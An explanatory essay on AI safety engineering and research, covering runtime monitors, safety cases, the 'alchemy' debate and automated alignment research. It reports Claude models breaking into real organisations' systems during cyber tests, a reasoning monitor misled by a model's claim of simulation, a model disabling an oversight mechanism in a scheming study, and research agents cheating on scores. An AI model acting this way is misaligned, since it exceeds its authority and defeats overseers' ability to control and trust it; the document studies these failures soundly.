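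*Aero-VPA* (2026) tests a simple combination of a learned program that flies a drone and a set of rules that can override it, for example by making the drone back off. On one difficult mission, the program succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts without the rules and in 20 of 36 with them. Repeat runs gave 6 and 19 successes. The rules nearly tripled the success rate, but the drone still failed almost half the time because the rules can't always supply a good manoeuvre after stopping a bad one.

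The National Academies describe neurosymbolic models as hand-tailored to particular tasks, good mainly in simulated environments and poor at handling complex or unfamiliar ones. Foundation models may help because they recognise far more kinds of objects than earlier networks did, but they also reintroduce an opaque component, which supplies the facts that the rules use.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

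Suppose a car has six channels for detecting pedestrians. Each misses 3% of them, and the car brakes if any channel detects someone. If the channels fail independently, the car misses a pedestrian with probability

0.03⁶ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

Six mediocre detectors would then make an extremely reliable one. But suppose that 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects all six at once, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. The probability of a miss can't fall below

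0.01 × 0.03 = 3 × 10⁻⁴

This is about 400,000 times as high, and adding a seventh channel wouldn't lower it. To stay under one miss in a billion, the six channels could share only about one in 100 million of their misses. Engineers therefore look for channels that fail for different reasons. The National Academies suggest radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) because they can work well when a camera fails.

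Redundancy also increases false alarms. If each of the six channels wrongly reports a pedestrian in 1% of scenes, independently of the others, at least one will do so in about 6% of scenes. A car that keeps braking when no pedestrian is there may cause a crash behind it. Engineers could require at least two channels to agree. Under the same assumption, this would reduce false alarms to about 0.15% of scenes, but the car would miss about 200 times as many pedestrians.

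### Monitors, shields and fallback

Engineers can also guard a network with a runtime monitor or with a shield, which blocks actions that would break a rule. The Simplex architecture is based on switching to a backup controller, as in the electricity grid. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the main controller can be complex and unverified, but engineers verify the backup and the switch.

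The drone that must stay below a 3-metre ceiling, for example, can slow its climb by at most 5 metres per second squared. Suppose it is at 2.5 metres and rising at 2 metres per second, and the network commands it to keep that speed for the next tenth of a second. If it obeyed, it would reach 2.7 metres and need another 0.4 metres to stop, so it would hit the ceiling. The monitor rejects the command and the backup controller brakes at once, which stops the drone at 2.9 metres. This calculation uses only the drone's height, speed and maximum deceleration, so it works for any network.

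Automatic safety overrides also work for human pilots, whose thinking is no easier to inspect than an AI system's. US F-16 fighters have a system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

A newer system, Guardrails, intervenes gradually, blending the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller as the aircraft nears a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the system passed all 14 test points on a modified F-16 in September 2024, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Fourteen successes alone would be compatible with a failure rate of about 19%. But the tests were hard, and the designers also had a mathematical argument that Guardrails keeps the aircraft within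 its limits.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, extended the approach to groups of F-16s flown by neural networks. They proved that runtime checks prevent collisions even though the networks sometimes give unsafe commands. Nobody has to verify the backup controller in advance, because the system checks the controller's plans during flight.

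In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently once it has taken over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues let the network resume control afterwards and retrained it to take fewer dangerous actions. They tested this on a rover crossing a field of obstacles and on an artificial pancreas.

A backup controller is usually worse at the task than the main one, so a monitor that switches to it too readily makes the system "very safe but otherwise inefficient" (*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). Some systems have no good fallback. A medical chatbot, for example, can't send every user to hospital.

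A monitor also needs accurate information about the conditions it checks. An aircraft can measure its altitude with simple instruments, but a car's monitor can't respond to a person in the road unless a sensor detects them. If the monitor uses the same camera as the network it checks, both will miss any pedestrian the camera fails to capture.

### Four qualities of a learned component

The National Academies want researchers to improve four qualities that would make learned components easier to build into safe systems.

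| Quality | What the component should provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | A reliable measure of uncertainty for each output | The camera can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, so the car slows down |
| Traceability | A way to trace an error to the training data or to use outside the operational domain | After a near miss, engineers discover that the training images contained few wheelchairs |
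| Awareness of its own competence | A warning when an input lies outside what it has learned | An X-ray model flags signs of a disease that was not in its training data |
| Robustness | Accurate output under a known range of disturbances | The camera still works in rain up to a stated intensity |

A component's uncertainty estimates are useful only if it is right in about 99% of the cases where it reports 99% confidence. Conformal prediction is one way to achieve this on average. Engineers also need to know where the uncertainty comes from. More training data can reduce uncertainty caused by having too few examples, but not uncertainty about things the sensors can't detect, such as what is around a corner from a camera.

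Awareness of competence may be the hardest of the four to achieve. According to the National Academies, networks learn only the features they need for their training task. A network that has learned to distinguish cars from buses by length alone might treat a horse-drawn carriage as a car without flagging it as unfamiliar. Engineers can test a novelty detector only with novelties they have thought of, and once they have pictures of carriages, they will usually add them to the training data. Before the system is in use, they can't check whether the novelties in their tests resemble those it will encounter.

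Detecting when a system has left its operational domain is easier but still imperfect. A car designed for motorways in daylight and good weather can use satellite positioning to check which road it is on. But it may need a camera to recognise fog, and if it misses the fog, it could keep driving in conditions it wasn't designed for.

### The safety case

Someone has to judge whether these parts together make a system safe enough. In many industries, the developer writes a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

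A fragment of a safety case for a self-driving car might look like this:

- **Claim:** On dry roads in daylight, at up to 50 km/h, the car detects a pedestrian in its lane in time to stop in at least 99.9% of encounters.
- **Argument:** The car brakes if either the camera or the radar detects her, so it fails only if both miss her.
- **Evidence:** In 5,000 independent staged encounters, the two never missed the pedestrian together, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 0.06%.
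- **Doubt:** All the dummies were adult-sized, and both sensors may find children harder to detect.

The evidence is strong enough for the claim only if the dummies represent real pedestrians. The company could repeat the tests with child-sized dummies, or restrict the claim to adults and find another way to protect children. Writing the doubt down gives a reviewer something specific to question.

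UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, builds on this method. It requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim, and its safety cases cover design decisions, risk assessments, tests and safeguards. The National Academies stress that a safety case evolves with the system.

Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have begun to borrow the idea of safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have written a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. In 2025 they followed it with a sketch of a safety case for "AI control", safeguards that should work even if the model tries to get around them.

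Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety-engineering tradition, criticize this work. In the cyberattack template, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why a system that fails the chosen test tasks would also fail at real attacks. They also object that AI developers mostly argue from tests of the finished model. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the evidence.

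They are right that the argument is missing, but the comparison with engines is harder to apply. An engineer can explain why a stronger fan blade survives a bird strike, whereas nobody can yet explain with similar confidence which training decision keeps a model honest. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes, all of which modern AI lacks. It proposes reusable templates with AI-specific types of claims and evidence. These templates can help developers avoid missing a step, but they don't help where the evidence doesn't exist.

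### Systems and models

In the early 2000s the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed STAMP, an account of how accidents happen. According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), it treats safety as a property that emerges from interactions among people, machines and their environment, so work on the AI model alone is important but not enough. Analysts draw a diagram of who controls what and who gets feedback, and look for paths that lead to harm. For a medical chatbot, they might find that the hospital can change the chatbot's instructions but never learns what happened to patients the chatbot told to stay at home.

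The method doesn't need probabilities, which Leveson considers unknowable. This helps with AI systems that have no accident record, but it also means the analysis can't show that the risk is below a threshold. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recommends the method but warns that any such diagram is incomplete, and that adding detail makes it easier to mistake a passed analysis for a safe system.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most defences against misuse must lie outside the model, for example in email scanners. A phishing email can look exactly like an ordinary one, since the harmful part is often the web page it links to. A model that writes the email has no access to that page, so it could prevent phishing only by refusing to write emails at all.

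Their essay allows for exceptions. Some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, so a model should refuse to produce it. They also think it makes sense to study models when people rely on them too much for medical or legal advice. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that developers should decide case by case where best to intervene and that the best place is sometimes the model, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest.

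Every system that contains a general-purpose model also inherits that model's hazards. According to the National Academies, the known faults of language models include invented facts and a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If several hospitals build assistants on the same model, the assistants all start with the same faults, though each hospital can add its own safeguards.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because a more general system has to work in more complex settings, each with its own hazards. It recommends simpler models for many safety-critical uses. This is good advice for a machine with a narrow task, such as an automatic brake, but less helpful for a chatbot that patients can ask about anything, since people use it because it is general.

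### When tests reached real systems

A false assumption about the surrounding system can make a test unsafe. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the computer systems of real organisations during tests of their cybersecurity skills. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Because these were tests of ability, the models ran without the safeguards of the released versions, which would have been reasonable if the test environment had been closed.

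Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents in July, after a search of about 141,000 records of test runs. That search missed a fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity.

Anthropic at first regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures, but revised that diagnosis in September after studying the first three more closely. It concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued their tasks recklessly. One model stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Another kept going when researchers replayed the situation with clearer signs that it was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

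Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, which supports the view that safety depends on the system. But the company also holds that a model should behave well when other protections fail. Isolation isn't always possible, because many useful agents need internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

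Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably detected this kind of behaviour. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

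## Whether research on safe AI is a science

Two of the funders' documents, *Science of Safe AI* and Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, have "science" in their titles, but the word mostly describes what the research aims to become. Schmidt Sciences itself thinks that developing the most advanced AI is more like alchemy than a mature science, because researchers add data and computing power, train models for longer and hope that the properties they want will emerge.

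### Alchemy and the steam engine

The comparison to alchemy became famous in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi of Google accepted a prize at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper he wrote with Benjamin Recht. According to Synced (2017), he told the audience that machine learning "has become alchemy". MindBlog's *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018) summarises his complaint that researchers don't know why some algorithms work and others don't, and that they have no rigorous criteria for choosing one design over another.

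Yann LeCun, Facebook's best-known AI researcher, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the telescope before optics. He also thought the accusation was dangerous. By his account, the field had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that their training would converge, even though they often worked very well.

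Rahimi explained in *Response to Yann LeCun* that he wanted simple experiments and theorems so that experienced researchers could pass on what they knew to newcomers. He wasn't asking for mathematics for its own sake. The two men were closer than the exchange suggests, since LeCun also wanted better understanding. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported his view that trial and error is an adolescent phase that many sciences have gone through. Cryptography may be an example. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) describes it as similar to alchemy until Claude Shannon, and later Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, gave it a theoretical basis.

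LeCun's history is a good argument for building things that work before anyone can explain them, but a weaker one for calling them safe. Trial and error works best when people notice the errors and can tolerate the harm they cause. James Watt could see within minutes whether an engine pumped water. A developer can see almost as quickly whether a chatbot answers questions, but not whether it will make a fatal mistake once in ten million conversations.

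Mature sciences usually have shared definitions, valid measurements, results that accumulate and theories that predict. Research on safe AI has each of these in only some areas.

### Shared definitions

The participants in NSF's workshop had no single definition of safety, and philosophers disagree about what counts as research on it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the simple answer that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems. They argue that this conflicts with the way many people in the field talk, for example when they define the field's goal in terms of catastrophes that future systems might cause. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on 17 interviews, found that experts who worry about such catastrophes are more divided on basic questions than outsiders might expect.

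Researchers share exact definitions of many properties narrower than safety. In the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, for example, one team's counterexample shows that another team's claimed proof is wrong. A field can do without an agreed definition of its subject if its members agree on what they are measuring. Biologists still argue about what a species is, but they agree on how to sequence a genome.

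The disagreement is more damaging when it concerns what is being measured. Many researchers now test models for misalignment, but Schmidt Sciences still lists how to define and quantify misalignment among its open questions.

### Valid measurement

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, sharply criticizes the field's measurements. It compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

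A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The researchers, some of whom had raised the animals like children, noted the most impressive examples and didn't ask how often such combinations would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. The videos showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. One of Nim's sequences was 16 signs long and consisted of little more than "give", "orange", "eat", "me" and "you" in varying order. He may have learned only that signing a lot brought food sooner. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the field.

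Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, a lack of proper controls and no clear account of what would count against the hypothesis. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs because nothing else mattered. The model then came across information that its developers wanted something else, and in some runs it took an unethical step, such as disabling an oversight mechanism. Either scheming or obedience to a forceful instruction might explain this behavior. Repeating the test with a milder instruction can help to separate the two explanations.

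The critics take the risk seriously and want better experiments. Some experiments already meet their standard. Schoen and colleagues found that a model took fewer covert actions when they raised its awareness of being tested, and more when they lowered it. This is much better evidence of a causal link than a single alarming transcript. Outside language models, researchers can use Waymo's crash reports to compare its cars with human drivers by the number of people injured. Measurement is fairly good where researchers can count injuries or change one condition at a time, but poor where they have to infer an intention from what a model writes.

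### Results that accumulate

In some areas, researchers do build on and correct earlier work. Recht, who shared Rahimi's prize, later led the study that tested image classifiers on new photographs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues then corrected its estimate of how much accuracy the classifiers had lost. Verifiers have also become much faster at running the same checks on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

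Findings about language models don't last as long, because developers replace the models every few months and researchers then have to check whether a feature or weakness they found in the old model also exists in the new one. Researchers also lose time by repeating each other's work. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability rediscover existing methods because they pay too little attention to mainstream conferences.

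Negative results can accumulate too. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its disappointing findings on sparse autoencoders, which may have saved other teams months of work. Alchemists often kept their recipes secret and seldom helped each other in this way.

### Theory that predicts

Control theory predicts how early a drone must brake to stay below a ceiling, and the prediction holds whichever network is flying it. Nobody has a comparable theory to predict what a network will learn. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues had to test their 50 networks to find out which ones did badly on pixelated images.

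The most basic concepts, such as "goal", may also need work. According to Schmidt Sciences, a model that appears to pursue a goal may have a stable internal plan, but it may also be following shallow patterns or playing a role that the prompt suggested. Models that differ in this way could behave alike in every test but differently in a new situation. Schmidt Sciences wants researchers to find out when the concept of a goal helps predict behaviour.

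It also calls for "safety scaling laws", which would relate risky properties, such as how long a model can work on its own, to its size and the computing power it uses. One result already resembles such a law. Jones and colleagues used a straight line to forecast harmful answers, and this was a real prediction because it could have turned out wrong. But the line doesn't explain why the model gives those answers, so developers can't tell whether it will hold for the next model. Medieval sailors' tide tables had a similar limit, since each predicted high water only in the port it was compiled for.

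### A new kind of engineering

These gaps may matter less if the field is a branch of engineering. MindBlog quotes LeCun's reply to Rahimi's charge: "It's not alchemy, it's engineering." For machine learning in cars, robots and power grids, the National Academies similarly call for a new engineering discipline that draws on both machine learning and systems engineering.

They think a new discipline is necessary because the two existing communities have different methods, standards and cultures. Machine learning researchers have concentrated almost entirely on the performance of single components. A team that raises a camera's accuracy on a well-known set of photographs from 96% to 97% can publish the result, even if nobody installs the camera in a car. Safety engineers begin with the whole car. They write specifications and use failure mode and effects analysis to list the ways each part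 can fail and work out the consequences. If the camera is 97% accurate, they want to know what the car does in the other 3% of cases.

The National Academies want machine learning researchers to think about whole systems. Safety engineers, in turn, have to accept the distinctive features of machine learning. Their standards require components that people can interpret and trace, and learned components don't yet meet this requirement. Some car makers have started to combine machine learning with safety engineering, for example by switching off automated driving when the risk is higher.

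The history of steam power supports the engineering view in one respect. Boilers kept exploding for decades after physicists worked out thermodynamics, and inspections and design codes did much to make them safer. Engineers can similarly make a learned component safer with monitors, backup controllers and reports of near misses, without a theory of what the component has learned.

But boiler inspectors could rely on knowledge of steel and pressure that also applied to the next boiler. Engineers who test a neural network often don't know which results will apply to the next version. The National Academies' research agenda includes new theory for learning algorithms, so their engineering discipline would need some of the science that Schmidt Sciences wants to fund. The need is greatest for systems like the medical chatbot, which engineers can't surround with brakes and radar.

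### Who belongs to the field

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied some of the people who do this research. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its founding ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, from longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, and from the study of threats to humanity's survival. The researchers analysed four of the community's activities:

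- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- research papers
- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce each other. A student might read about AI risk in a campus group, take a job at an AI company and spend the evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. Ahmed and colleagues think outsiders need to understand the community's culture to evaluate its claims, because its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations.

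This account covers an influential part of the field, but not all of it. Most of NSF's grantees, for instance, came from older fields such as control theory, which have their own conferences and traditions.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tried to map AI safety research through its publications. In November 2023 they searched two databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed references from 11 influential works. This gave them 2,783 papers, which they narrowed to 383 and sorted by eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, a category that includes the papers on threats to humanity's survival.

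They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering. They argue that equating it with the risk of extinction may make researchers with other motives feel excluded, mislead the public about the field, and lead people who doubt such risks to resist safety measures in general.

The proportions partly reflect how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers. The word "robust" brings in many papers on noisy data, and they acknowledge that they largely left out forum posts and preprints, where much of the work on extreme risks appears. Their review is good evidence that a large body of safety research has little to do with extinction, but it can't establish what share of the whole field that research makes up. It also covers only the period before most of the funders' programmes began.

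Research on extreme risks is also related to AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as biased decisions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then examined who had written papers together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields.

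The division is probably less sharp than the 83.1% suggests, since about half of these authors matched keywords from both subjects. But it can still waste effort. Safety researchers study opaque models under the name "interpretability" and ethics researchers under the name "transparency", so each group may miss results the other has already published.

### Who sets the agenda

In a 2023 *Science* editorial, "AI safety on whose terms?", Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that technologists alone shouldn't decide which risks count and whose values AI should follow. Other critics have since focused on money and access. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* presents a collection of papers, including the one by Ahmed and colleagues. The collection's introduction contends that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what can be said about AI in mainstream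 computer science publications.

Transformer gives some examples. A former OpenAI employee described a large team of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications, and said that this influenced which projects people started. Outside the companies, most organisations depend on donors with ties to effective altruism. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers close to them, and called it "misguided". If he is right, a handful of people sent many young researchers in the wrong direction. But this is one rival's opinion, and others would point to the successes of interpretability research.

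Researchers have several replies. Until recently, most academics regarded alignment as a fringe pursuit and federal agencies had little interest in it, so private donors paid for research that might otherwise not have happened. Traditional publishing is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science is unreliable too, because the work is hard and unpaid and some reviewers hand it to ChatGPT. These are fair reasons for publishing quickly and openly, but they don't address the worry about conflicts of interest, which independent reviewers could at least reduce.

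The large funders also pay for work that disagrees with them or sets other priorities. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which published the criticism. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it supported the National Academies study, which restricted safety to physical harm. Schmidt Sciences helped fund Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review. Still, it is hard to find even a critic of the field who doesn't depend on one of these funders.

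### Automating the research

AI agents can already do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, invented facts and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each one for about half an hour on a single graphics processor and learned from one another's scores.

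A separate program calculated how much of the gap to perfect behaviour each method closed on three to five tests:

closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

If a model was honest in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The program combined the test results by taking their geometric mean, so results of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 gave the cube root of 0.08, or about 0.43. A method scored zero overall if it brought no improvement on just one of the tests, so an agent couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest one. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

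The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top methods also worked on tests that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults, from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction.

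Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150. For three of the seven faults, no human idea that preserved the model's abilities scored above zero. A single revision might have raised some of these scores, since an idea that helped on two tests but did slightly worse on a third would have scored zero.

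The researchers also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, or by hiding a step that broke the rules. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that the tests only approximate misalignment in real use, and that nobody has checked whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

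Choosing what to study is harder to automate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two research proposals an experienced safety researcher would prefer. On 92 pairs of proposals, Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time, only just better than guessing. Other researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time. None of the other leading models in the study did clearly better than chance, and Fable 5 agreed only 48% of the time when set to reason briefly.

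The human figure of 77% applies only to pairs on which people were likely to agree. Baig and colleagues had ten researchers score 135 proposals written by an AI model. When they compared two proposals that addressed the same question, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't increase agreement, but agreement rose to 68% for judgements in which a researcher was strongly confident after a discussion. The benchmark uses only such judgements, with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale.

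The agents' success and the models' failure on *TASTE* fit the view that AI does well where the field has clear measures. An agent trying to reduce deception gets a score soon after each attempt, while a model judging a proposal can only guess what a researcher would think of it. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the agents had many attempts and the judges had one. But the 53% doesn't depend on AI's abilities. Safety researchers have tests for several known faults but no agreed way to tell which new projects are worth doing.

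A higher score on *TASTE* wouldn't fill that gap, because it would show only that a model's preferences match the researchers' preferences, which may be wrong. To check the researchers' preferences, someone would have to carry out both projects in a pair and compare the results. Even that might not be enough for research on the risks of future systems, since nobody can yet observe whether such research prevented any harm.
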